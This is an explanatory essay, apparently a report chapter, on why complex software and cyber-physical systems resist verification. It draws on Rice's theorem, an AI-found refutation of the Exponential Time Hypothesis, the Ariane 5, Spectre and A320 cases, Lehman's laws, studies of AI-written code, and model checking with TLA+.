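A timing bug may depend on only a few factors. A tester who had listed "delay between check and update" as a factor could have found the DynamoDB race with a small set of tests. But ordinary lists of inputs and settings do not include such delays, and the tester would also need a way to pause one program at the right moment.

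With feedback, the list of factors grows as the system runs. A controller that reads its sensors ten times a second takes 600 readings in a minute, and its own earlier actions affect each one. A tester can choose the starting conditions but cannot freely set the later readings. The failure may still have a simple cause, as Alice's did, but a test has to create the right situation and run long enough for the feedback to produce the failure.

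Testers have to divide continuous quantities into ranges, and a test at one value can miss a failure elsewhere in the same range. The car from the first section brakes at 5 metres per second squared with an obstacle 45 metres ahead, so it stops in time from any speed up to about 21.2 metres per second. If the tester treats 20 to 25 as one range and tries only 20, the car passes, although it would crash from most speeds in that range. Narrower ranges help but require more tests. With ten ranges for each quantity, covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests and covering all groups of six takes at least a million.

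Producing realistic sensor data adds further work. Foretellix notes that it is easy to specify a scenario such as a truck approaching from the left while a pedestrian starts to cross, but much harder to turn that scenario into matching streams of camera and radar data. Combinatorial testing is still well worth doing for such systems, but it cannot show that the untested combinations are safe.

### What no program can decide

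A computer can also examine a program's instructions instead of running tests, but this has a limit too. By Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, no checking program can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none have.

No program can always tell whether another program will ever send the command to release a car's brakes. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, a programmer could write a program Q that runs P, blocks any brake-release command P sends, and releases the brakes once P finishes. Q would release the brakes if and only if P finishes, so running the checker on Q would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always tell whether other programs finish. If one could, a programmer could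 use it to write a program that predicts whether it will itself finish and then does the opposite.

The theorem does not rule out proving that one particular program is safe, and the braking proof in the first section is an example. A checker can also avoid the limit by answering "don't know" in some cases, or by accepting only programs written in a restricted style. Engineers sometimes overstate the limit. Sandia's slides describe securing an arbitrary program as "not just hard; it's impossible", which is right if it means that no single method works for every program. But they also call its vulnerabilities "unprovable and unknowable", which does not follow from the theorem.

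The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited memory. A controller with n bits of memory and a finite set of inputs has at most 2ⁿ states. A program can in principle explore them all and answer the question. Adding continuous motion to the model can make the question undecidable again, but for software alone the obstacle is the time the search would take, because of state explosion.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

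Much of the theory about how long such checks take concerns satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Engineers can write a formula that is true exactly when a system follows its own rules but breaks its specification. Any solution to the formula then describes a bug, and if there is no solution, the system has no bug of that kind.

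In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "a, or b, or not c". Trying every combination of true and false values for n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If they are right, a better method might shrink the exponent, but its worst-case time would still grow exponentially with n.

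AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes OpenAI's proof in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a comparatively small factor, its algorithm takes time

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every fixed c. A computer has checked a slightly weaker version of the proof in the proof language Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which also has a Lean proof, reports that an internal Claude model found a similar algorithm on 16 October without human input.

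The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.97 at a million variables, before any constant multiplier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it does no better than trying every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The refutation therefore doesn't directly affect engineers who check real systems. They already use solvers that try values, work out the consequences and learn a new condition from each contradiction. These solvers often handle very large formulas quickly, though they still fail on some. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will outperform them. Worst-case theories were a poor guide to how hard formulas are to solve in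 practice when researchers believed the hypothesis, and they still are now that it has been proved false.

The result does not settle P versus NP either, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and the new algorithm is much slower than that. It also gives no improvement for problems such as planning the shortest route through many cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that a related algebraic problem has no quick solution. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a long-standing "warmup" to proving the same for NP.

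State explosion would remain even with a faster SAT algorithm. Suppose a 64-bit counter starts at zero, goes up by one at each step and causes a fault only at its largest value, after about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps. A formula that follows the run step by step needs new variables for every step, so it would be too long to write down, even if a computer could solve it quickly. To find or exclude such a fault, engineers need an argument that does not follow every step, such as an invariant.

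## How do simplified models hide what matters?

A simplified model hides a danger when it leaves out something that the real system can do, and verifying the model will not reveal that danger. Engineers still have to simplify, because state explosion makes a complete model of any large system impossible to analyse. In *Formal Verification of Cyberphysical Systems* (Michael, Drusinsky and Wijesekera, 2021), Klaus Havelund of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory says that verifying software takes either a big proof effort or a big modelling effort, in which engineers write a simplistic model and verify that instead.

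### Sound and unsound models

Mitra and colleagues give an exact condition for a safe simplification. A model B is an abstraction of a system A if every execution of A is also an execution of B. Only the visible parts of the executions have to match, so B can omit details that do not affect the property under study. Because B includes every execution of A, A cannot reach a dangerous state if B cannot. A model that meets this condition is *sound*, but it usually also allows executions that A cannot produce.

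A clock that runs slightly fast or slow is a simple example. Nobody knows its exact rate, so the model lets it advance at any rate between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ, where ρ is the largest possible drift. After t seconds it reads between (1 − ρ)t and (1 + ρ)t. If ρ is one part in 10,000, the clock can be wrong by up to 0.36 seconds after an hour. A safety proof that covers every reading in this range also holds for the real clock, as long as its drift stays within ρ. A model with a perfect clock would be simpler but unsound, because it leaves out readings the real clock can give.

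A driverless shuttle with three states shows what can go wrong. It can be stopped with its doors open (Open), stopped with them closed (Closed) or moving with them closed (Moving). It departs only from Closed and returns to Closed when it stops. The safety rule is that it must never go straight from Open to Moving.

Suppose an analyst merges Open and Closed into a single state, Standing. Every real journey still appears in the smaller model, so the model is sound. But it no longer shows whether the doors are open, so a step from Standing to Moving might mean leaving with the doors open, and the analysis reports a violation that the real shuttle cannot commit. The analyst can remove this false alarm by splitting Standing in two again, and software can automate this kind of repair.

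Suppose that ice sometimes jams a door open while its sensor reports that it is closed. The real shuttle can then go from Open to Moving, but an analyst who assumes that sensors always work will leave that step out of the model. The model still has all three states, and the analyst can prove that it obeys the rule, even though the real shuttle can drive off with a door open.

A false alarm wastes time but makes someone look at the problem, while a behaviour missing from the model produces no warning. Ordinary simulations often miss behaviours in this way. Mitra and colleagues point out that popular tools such as Simulink follow one fixed course of events where the real system might take several, and record the state only at separate moments.

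### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. That system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

One function in this software aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature.

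The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had looked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value overflowed.

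The analysis had in effect produced seven warnings, and the engineers dismissed three as false alarms. They were right for Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so the tests did not include the trajectory data that would have exposed the error.

A second false assumption turned the overflow into a disaster. The designers had assumed that any such error came from a random hardware fault, so the computer shut itself down to let a backup take over. The backup ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

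Simulations of the whole flight could have revealed the fault, but engineers had used software stand-ins for the inertial units. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure. Lions and his board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about its input values.

A formal proof might not have saved the rocket. If engineers had given a verification tool Ariane 4's range for the horizontal value, the proof would have succeeded. Without a range, the tool would have flagged the conversion, and somebody would again have had to decide whether the alarm was false.

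### Spectre and Meltdown

Ariane's engineers had the wrong model of the rocket's flight, while Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws that researchers made public in January 2018, came from an incomplete model of the computer. Programmers usually reason about a processor through its *instruction set architecture*, which specifies what each instruction does to the processor's stored values and to memory, but not how long it takes. This leaves chip designers free to make instructions faster.

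Speculative execution is one way processors save time. When a program reaches a test whose result is not yet available, the processor predicts the result and continues. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work. But any data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache, a small memory much faster than main memory. A program can detect this by timing its own reads.

Paul Kocher and colleagues, who described Spectre, showed how to exploit this in a program that checks whether a position lies within a list before reading it:

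1. The attacker runs the program repeatedly with valid positions, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then supplies a position beyond the end of the list. The processor predicts success again and reads a secret byte from that position.
3. The program's next instruction uses the byte to choose one of 256 places in a table, and the processor fetches the contents of that place into the cache.
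4. The check fails. The processor discards the byte but does not clear the cache.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. The fastest one reveals the byte.

Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel chips, used a similar leak to read the operating system's memory. The chip briefly continued with a forbidden read before blocking it.

The false assumption was that discarded instructions leave no trace that a program can detect. According to the instruction set architecture, a program with a correct check never reads beyond its list, and a proof of this is valid. The architecture remains a sound model of the results that programs calculate, because Spectre does not change them, but it is unsound for secrecy because timing can carry information. Researchers had known since the 1990s that timing could reveal encryption keys, but they had overlooked that it could also reveal data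 read by instructions that, according to the model, never ran.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising on autopilot in clear, smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and there were 22 minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of US accident records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says the drop lasted four or five seconds. It probably happened while control was switching between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

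Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Regulators ordered airlines to replace the affected ELAC version, L104, before the next flight, usually by reverting to the previous one. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, puts the recall at about 6,000 aircraft. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the fault could in the worst case move the elevator far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

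Engineers have long known that a high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Several channels perform the same calculation and take the majority result, so that a single corrupted one is rejected. Software can also keep spare copies of critical values. The Airbus A380's landing-gear software, which Daniels helped write, kept three copies of each, one with every bit inverted, so that it could detect and restore a damaged copy.

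The false assumption in L104 appears to be that data stays as the software wrote it, but this is an inference. The regulators call the ELAC malfunction only a possible contributing factor, and EASA's directive of July 2026 does not mention radiation. SIDC reports that Airbus tested many scenarios on a simulator and ruled out every other explanation. It also notes that no solar particle storm was under way that day, which makes a cosmic ray more likely than the solar radiation Airbus mentioned.

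Daniels wrote in May 2026, while the investigation was still open, that outsiders could only guess at the cause. He guessed that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked spare copies of its critical data. The remedy, returning to older software, fits this explanation because it does not reduce the radiation.

### Smith and Fetzer on the limits of proof

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), prepared for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that proofs cannot close the gap between a model and the world. One of his examples was a false alarm in 1960, when a radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack on the United States. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, it took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the radar had picked up echoes from the moon. Smith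 asked whether a proof that the warning system was correct would have prevented the mistake.

He thought it would not. Designers must first choose a way to conceive of the problem, for instance by treating any large object that rises over the horizon as a missile. They write a specification in those terms, and a proof can show that the program satisfies it. But the program acts on the real world. If the designers forgot the moon, a program that satisfies the specification will report the moon as an attack. Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, summarises the argument this way: verification relates a system to a model, but no theory relates the model to the real world. Smith thought some omission was unavoidable, because every act of analysis "does a certain amount of violence to its subject matter".

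The philosopher James Fetzer found a similar gap inside the computer. In *Program verification* (1988) he argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it, but a program makes a physical machine act. Only observation can show how a machine behaves, and observation never gives certainty. He concluded that it is "not even a theoretical possibility" for verification to guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability. Smith's argument fits Ariane 5, whose engineers misjudged the flight, while Fetzer's fits Spectre and probably the A320.

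Ten researchers, including Nancy Leveson, responded angrily to Fetzer's article in a 1989 letter, *Editorial Process Verification*. They said he had misrepresented their goal, which was never an absolute guarantee. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had already written that confidence in a proven program would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics" (quoted in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a bibliography of the dispute). Even that was too optimistic, because Spectre exploited chips that were working as their designers intended.

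In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) briefly refutes the claim that verification is impossible. Every program satisfies a specification with no requirements, so at least one proof about a real program exists. This defeats the claim as worded, but such a proof doesn't protect anyone. A later post by Fetzer is more helpful because he accepts that verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics. This leaves less to disagree about, since applied mathematicians also prove results about models and rely on measurement to check whether the models fit.

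Leveson later came close to Smith's position. In a 2020 column that egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that unsafe requirements cause virtually all accidents involving software.

### Writing the assumptions down

The best reply to Smith is that all engineering depends on models. A bridge designer calculates with an idealised beam, and no formal proof shows that the real steel will behave like it. The designer therefore tests samples of the steel, adds a safety margin and inspects the bridge in use. Software engineers can do the same with their assumptions once they have stated them.

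*What can we expect from program verification?* (Jackson, 2006) describes several approaches, including the four-variable model, which separates the quantities a system monitors, the quantities it controls, the computer's inputs, and its outputs. Engineers write down how the physical world behaves, how sensors produce the inputs, and how the outputs affect the world. They then work out what the program must do for the whole system to meet its requirement.

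For the braking car, an engineer might assume that:

- full braking always slows the car by at least 4 metres per second squared
- the brakes take effect within half a second
- the sensor never overstates the distance to the obstacle by more than one metre.

At 20 metres per second, the car needs up to 50 metres to stop, plus 10 metres for the delay and one for the sensor error. The program must therefore brake by the time the sensor reads 61 metres. Unlike the original model, this one does not require constant deceleration, so it can cover an autopilot that brakes unevenly. Engineers can measure all three figures on a test track, and the car can check its deceleration every time it brakes. The A380 landing-gear software similarly counted the corrupted values it found.

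Formal modelling can also uncover assumptions that nobody knew they were making. After Alice's failure, Mitra and colleagues recommended *open models*, in which the designer of each component must define how the component responds to everything its surroundings might do. The designers of Alice's path follower would then have had to consider a sharp turn at low speed, instead of assuming the planner would never request one. Knut Åkesson, an automation researcher, told Michael and colleagues that when a check reports a violation, the mistake is often in the formal specification rather than the system.

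But engineers can measure and monitor only the assumptions they have thought of. Jackson notes that a lift's power can fail, its motor can burn out and its cable can snap, and adds that there is "no bound to the failure possibilities". Successful tests do not remove this problem. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that agreement between prediction and observation can only partially confirm a model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed to outside influences.

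Part of Smith's argument still holds. No proof, whether written by a person or an AI system, can show that its assumptions about the world are true or that the list of them is complete. A proof is still very useful if people can check that list, because it replaces a question about infinitely many executions. For Ariane 5's overflow, they would have had to compare one number with a trajectory the project already had. For Spectre, they would first have had to realise that discarded instructions could matter. People also have to recheck the list whenever the system or its surroundings change, and nobody did so adequately when Ariane 4's software was moved to the faster Ariane 5.

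## Why does complexity keep accumulating?

Complexity accumulates because people keep asking systems to do more, and engineers usually meet each request by adding to what they already have. Removing old parts takes time and might break something, so engineers do it less often. Ariane 5, for example, kept a function from Ariane 4 that it did not need.

### Growth in spacecraft and aircraft

After software caused problems on several missions, NASA (2009) published its *Study on Flight Software Complexity*, which defines complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify. The study counted lines of code on missions since 1968 and found roughly tenfold growth per decade in some parts of the agency.

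The growth rate depends on where the count begins. The Mariner 6 probe of 1969 had 30 lines of code and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter of 2005 had 545,000, about fifteenfold growth per decade. Counting from the Viking landers of 1975, which had 5,000 lines, growth is about fivefold per decade. AVSI's *Exponential Growth of System Complexity*, from an aerospace industry group, reports a rate similar to this lower one for aircraft, whose code has doubled about every four years for at least five decades.

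The team found no growth trend in code size at NASA's Goddard and Marshall centres or at the Applied Physics Laboratory, which also builds spacecraft. Goddard's engineers had expected this, because many of their science missions resemble one another. But they predicted much more code for LISA, a planned trio of spacecraft that would measure changes of about an atom's width in the distances between them. LISA needed roughly twice the usual number of sensors and control modes. Code therefore grew where missions became more ambitious, not simply with time.

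Costs have also risen at different rates in different industries. *Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM)* (Eremenko and Wiedenman, 2011) presented figures for META, a DARPA programme that aimed to shorten the development of military vehicles. Since 1960, costs had grown by 4% a year for cars and 8 to 12% a year for aerospace systems. At 8% a year, costs double every nine years. Computer chip costs had hardly changed since 1970.

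These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which averaged about 4% a year for US consumer prices between 1960 and 2011. In real terms, cars barely became more expensive and chips became much cheaper, so only the aerospace figure shows a clear increase. The slide also doesn't define "cost", which could mean the cost of designing a product or the price of buying one.

### Where the complexity comes from

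NASA's team separates *essential functionality*, which a system needs to meet its requirements, from *incidental complexity*, which comes from choices about how to build it. Engineers can move essential functionality, for instance from a spacecraft to its ground station, but can remove it only by dropping a requirement.

Some requirements should be dropped. On one mission, a scientist asked for 99% complete data, so the software team built a system with redundant parts and fast fault detection. The scientist quickly relaxed the requirement when somebody questioned it, but the team had already done the work.

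Even a necessary feature becomes harder to add as a system grows, because it has to work with every feature already there. The tenth feature creates nine new pairs to consider, and the hundredth creates 99. AVSI estimates that the F-35 fighter had 177 times as much code as the F-16 and took 298 times the effort to program, or about 1.7 times the effort per line. This is weak evidence, because almost all of AVSI's estimates fit the formula "effort equals size to the power 1.1" and so probably come from a cost model instead of records of the work. The estimates are also inconsistent with AVSI's claim that costs rise exponentially with the amount of code.

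Fault protection, the software that detects and responds to problems, adds complexity of its own. Each new function brings new checks, and the number of ways failures can combine grows faster than the number of checks. NASA's engineers traditionally added fault protection on top of the normal control software. This gave a spacecraft two systems that could take command, and engineers had to keep them from interfering with each other. Robert Rasmussen of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory argued that one control system could do both jobs, since both depend on the spacecraft's current state, its expected behaviour and the state it should reach.

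Old code can also stay in use after the team that understood it has left. Managers like to reuse "flight-proven" software because they believe it lowers risk, but often it was not designed for reuse, and programmers have ended up examining almost every line. Requirements writers have frequently left out their reasons, which makes it hard for a later team to know what it can safely remove.

Other complexity moves from the software to the people who operate it. A team under pressure to finish may leave a defect in place if operators can work around it. Each workaround is small, but a mission can accumulate hundreds, and its operators have to remember them all.

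Most of NASA's recommendations concern incidental complexity. Projects should record a reason for every requirement, consult operators early and use tools that scan code for errors. They should also spend more on *architecture*, the overall plan of how the parts fit together. According to a standard cost model, architecture should take 21% of the software budget for a program of 100,000 lines, and more for larger ones. The telephone company AT&T held over 700 architecture reviews between 1989 and 2000, and each review saved an average of $1 million on projects of 100,000 lines.

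Some of this advice was already in NASA's documents. The team blamed tight schedules and a lack of enforcement, and noted that project managers had no incentive to spend money on improvements that would benefit only later missions.

### Lehman's laws

The computer scientist Meir Lehman noticed similar patterns after studying how IBM developed software in 1968, including its operating system OS/360. Lehman, in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, lists eight "laws" for programs that deal with the real world:

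1. *Continuing change.* People must keep adapting a program, or it becomes less and less satisfactory.
2. *Increasing complexity.* A program becomes more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent this.
3. *Self-regulation.* Many separate decisions and controls balance out, so measurements of the program and its development follow a roughly normal distribution.
4. *Conservation of organisational stability.* The average rate of useful work stays constant over the program's life.
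5. *Conservation of familiarity.* Successive releases contain similar amounts of change, because the people involved can absorb only so much at once.
6. *Continuing growth.* A program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users.
7. *Declining quality.* Users will think the program is getting worse unless its developers maintain it rigorously and adapt it to changes in its surroundings.
8. *Feedback.* Development is a system of many feedback loops, and people must treat it as one to improve it.

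Under the second law, developers who spend time simplifying a program have less time for new features, but if they don't simplify it, every new feature becomes harder to add. Lehman concludes that growth slows as a program ages in both cases. His explanation of the seventh law, which fits Ariane 5, is that a program contains assumptions about the world, and more of them become false as the world changes.

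The evidence was thin, however. Lehman had studied about five systems, with some twenty data points at best. He replied to critics that he had never claimed to derive the laws statistically and that they were an emerging theory. Researchers who later examined 30 web applications found significant support for continuing change and continuing growth, but not for increasing complexity. That result does not refute the second law, which makes an exception for systems whose developers work to simplify them, as these developers may have done. The exception makes the law hard to disprove, but it also means Lehman never called rising complexity inevitable.

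### Can modules reduce it?

The usual way to control complexity is to divide a program into modules that are each simple enough to understand. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) doubt that this reduces total complexity. They propose a principle of "conservation of complexity", by which a program can never be less complex than the problem it solves. Simpler modules therefore have more complex interactions, which fits Alice's failure at the intersection.

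The principle is a conjecture, and Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure either kind of complexity effectively. The principle also sets only a minimum. If any of Alice's 48 programs could affect any other, 1,128 pairs could interact. If engineers sort the programs into eight groups of six and let only one program in each group communicate with other groups, the number falls to 148, with 120 pairs within groups and 28 between them.

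Good modules can remove only the interactions that the problem doesn't require. No matter how Caltech divided Alice's software, some part of it had to account for how fast the wheels could turn.

Wassyng and colleagues recommend separating a system's safety functions completely from the rest, as Canadian regulations require for nuclear plants. At the Darlington plant in Ontario, the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code, while the control system had hundreds of thousands. The smaller safety programs are much easier to verify mathematically. A driverless car is harder to divide this way because it uses the same steering and brakes for driving and for avoiding crashes.

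### What machine learning adds

Machine learning weakens the boundaries between modules. Programmers use it when they cannot write down the behaviour they want, so they also cannot say exactly what the rest of the system should expect from a trained model. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google call the results technical debt, a metaphor for shortcuts that make later work harder, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

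"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how to weigh each input in combination with the others, so changing one input can alter the effect of all of them. Even correcting an input can cause harm. Suppose a car's sensor reports distances one metre too short, and a model trained on its readings has learned to brake later to compensate. If engineers correct the sensor without retraining the model, the car will brake a metre too late.

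Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its owners. Sculley and colleagues call these users *undeclared consumers*. When the owners improve the model, they can break programs they don't know about. Ordinary software can have hidden users too, but tools for tracing dependencies were far more common for code than for data.

Models can also affect the data they later learn from. Two models may influence each other through the outside world, for example if one chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews. When the first improves, customers click on different reviews, and the second learns from those clicks. The software doesn't connect the two models, so a diagram of it would not show the loop.

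Much of the debt is in ordinary code around the model. A mature system may be only 5% machine learning code, and most of the rest moves and converts data. Code from abandoned experiments can also remain in the system. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. Their paper draws on experience and does not measure how common these problems are.

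### AI-written code

AI now writes a large share of new software. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites Google's October 2024 report that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and a September 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that the share there was "70, 80, 90 percent". Engineers at Google reviewed and accepted the code. Interviews and similar evidence suggested that experienced developers still made the main design decisions.

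Several studies have found that code written by AI agents is harder to maintain. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had AI models make a second change to a program after either a person or an AI agent had made the first. Across four models and four sets of tasks, the second change failed more often when it built on an agent's code, although the effect varied. Standard measures of code quality did not explain the difference well. The clearest clue was that agents had subtly changed what the program did, which could create hidden interactions that a reviewer would miss. The experiment did not test whether people also find agents' code harder to build on.

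*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared projects that adopted agents as their first AI tool with projects that already used AI in their code editors. The first group became much faster and the second gained little speed, but complexity and warnings from code-scanning tools rose in both.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It covers 37,623 pull requests, proposed changes that other programmers can review before accepting. Five commercial agents wrote most of these, and people working on the same projects wrote 4,027. The researchers followed accepted changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and upkeep, the agents differed more from one another than from the humans. This suggests that poor maintainability is partly a fault of particular agents, which better ones may avoid. But 90 days is short compared with the decades over which aircraft and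 spacecraft software accumulates.

It is hard to find out whether anyone still understands the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses human review as a rough indicator of understanding in public AI projects from 224 organisations. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. By the end of that period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI, and some AI use may have gone undetected. Reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the code showed signs of AI.

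Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from people who ran fleets of agents, the lowest share for any group. For other contributors, the gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other code disappeared once the researchers weighted the results by contributor. People are clearly giving each line less attention, but the fall in review does not prove that they understand less, since a person can approve code without following it or understand code without reviewing it.

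AI could also reverse the trend. Under Lehman's second law, complexity grows unless people do enough work to hold it down, and agents make that work easier. A team could have them delete obsolete code and simplify old modules, which programmers rarely have time to do. The evidence of rising complexity suggests that many teams have so far used agents mainly to add code.

### Why chips were different

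Chips are the best evidence that more parts need not mean higher costs. Daniel Whitney, an MIT engineer, argued in 1996 that chips are a special case, and updated the argument in *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2005). By his figures, about 300 people could design a microprocessor with 3 million parts in three years (about 900 person-years), while an aircraft with as many parts might take 5,000 people five years (25,000 person-years).

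Chip designers save this effort by reusing small components. Specialists design and test a few kinds, which can take hundreds of people and millions of dollars. Other designers then combine millions of copies, following rules about size and spacing. They don't have to redesign the components for each chip, because a component behaves the same way in a large circuit as it does alone.

Whitney argues that mechanical engineers cannot copy this method because their parts transmit significant power. A chip component passes on a signal while drawing almost no power from the component before it, but an engine behaves differently when it drives a load. Isolating mechanical parts from each other as fully as electronic ones would require a turbine the size of a house to drive a propeller the size of a muffin fan.

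Power also produces side effects such as heat, vibration and wear. A chip can treat anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as zero, so small errors disappear, but a jet engine's rotor must be balanced to within a hundredth of a percent or it will explode. Mechanical parts usually do several jobs to save weight and space. The case of a car's automatic transmission holds the gears in position, contains the fluid, carries loads and reduces noise, so changing it for one purpose affects the others.

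Chips began to lose their advantage as designers packed components more tightly and ran them faster. Heat from one part can affect others even where the designers planned no connection between them. Whitney noted in 2005 that Apple's G5 desktop computer needed seven fans, and that chip designers again had to consider components and whole systems together.

His argument does not explain why software becomes more complex, because programs exchange information, not power. In principle, programmers could use standard parts with strict interfaces, as chip designers do. One obstacle is that large programs have much less repetition than chips. NASA's study quotes the historian Stuart Shapiro, who contrasts the "highly patterned complexity" of chips with the arbitrary complexity of software. Programs also share memory, processors and networks, so they can affect one another outside their planned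 interfaces unless engineers prevent it.

In an autonomous vehicle, software modules can also interact through the machine they control, as Alice's modules did through its brakes and steering. Stricter software interfaces could not have removed that physical connection, so the engineers had to account for it in the design.

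## How can a computer check every behaviour of a program?

A computer can explore every state a program can reach, or it can check a mathematical argument that covers them all without visiting each one. Most tools combine the two.

Two workers, A and B, share a record that holds the number of the latest plan, at first 0. A has plan 1 and B has the newer plan 2. Each worker takes up to three steps:

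1. *Read.* It copies the record's number into a private note.
2. *Check.* If its own plan is newer than the note, it goes on to the next step. Otherwise it finishes. Either way it resets the note to 0.
3. *Write.* It puts its own plan number in the record and finishes.

The specification requires that once a worker has finished, the record holds that worker's plan or a newer one. This protocol has the same kind of fault as the software behind the DynamoDB outage of October 2025.

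### Exploring the states one by one

A state consists of the numbers in the record and the two notes, and each worker's position (not started, has read, ready to write, or finished). Each of the three numbers can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 conceivable states.

Sifakis and others developed *model checking* around 1980 to search such states automatically. An explicit model checker begins with the initial state, tries every step that either worker could take next, and adds each new state to a list. It does the same from every state on the list until nothing new appears. In this case it finds only 19 states:

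- nine in which neither worker has written anything
- four in which A has written plan 1 and B has not finished
- four in which B has written plan 2 and A has not finished
- two in which both have finished, one with plan 2 in the record and one with plan 1.

The last of these violates the specification, because B has finished and the record holds an older plan. The checker also returns a run that leads there:

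| Step | Action | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A checks that 1 is newer than 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B reads 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B checks that 2 is newer than 0 | 0 |
| 5 | B writes plan 2 | 2 |
| 6 | A writes plan 1 | 1 |

Nine of the 20 possible orderings end this way. The checker does not need to follow all 20 separately, because they pass through the same few states.

The fix is to let a worker write only if its plan is newer than the one in the record, with the comparison and the write done as one indivisible step. At step 6, A now finds plan 2 in the record and finishes without writing. The checker finds 18 states and no violation.

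A person has to supply the model and the specification. *Towards formally analyzed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Szabó and Vörös, 2021) describes a typical workflow, in which engineers draw a component's behaviour as a state diagram, software translates the diagram into a mathematical model with clocks, and the model checker UPPAAL searches that model. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) compares the skill of choosing the right level of detail and the right properties to the skill of designing good tests.

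### TLA+ at Amazon

Amazon's cloud engineers have used model checking since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. They described their designs in TLA+, a mathematical language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a 2025 account by the Amazon engineers Brooker and Desai, reports that this exposed subtle bugs that testing would have missed and let teams attempt riskier improvements. Engineers modelled how the Aurora database commits a transaction and found that they could reduce the network round trips from two to one and a half without making the commit less safe.

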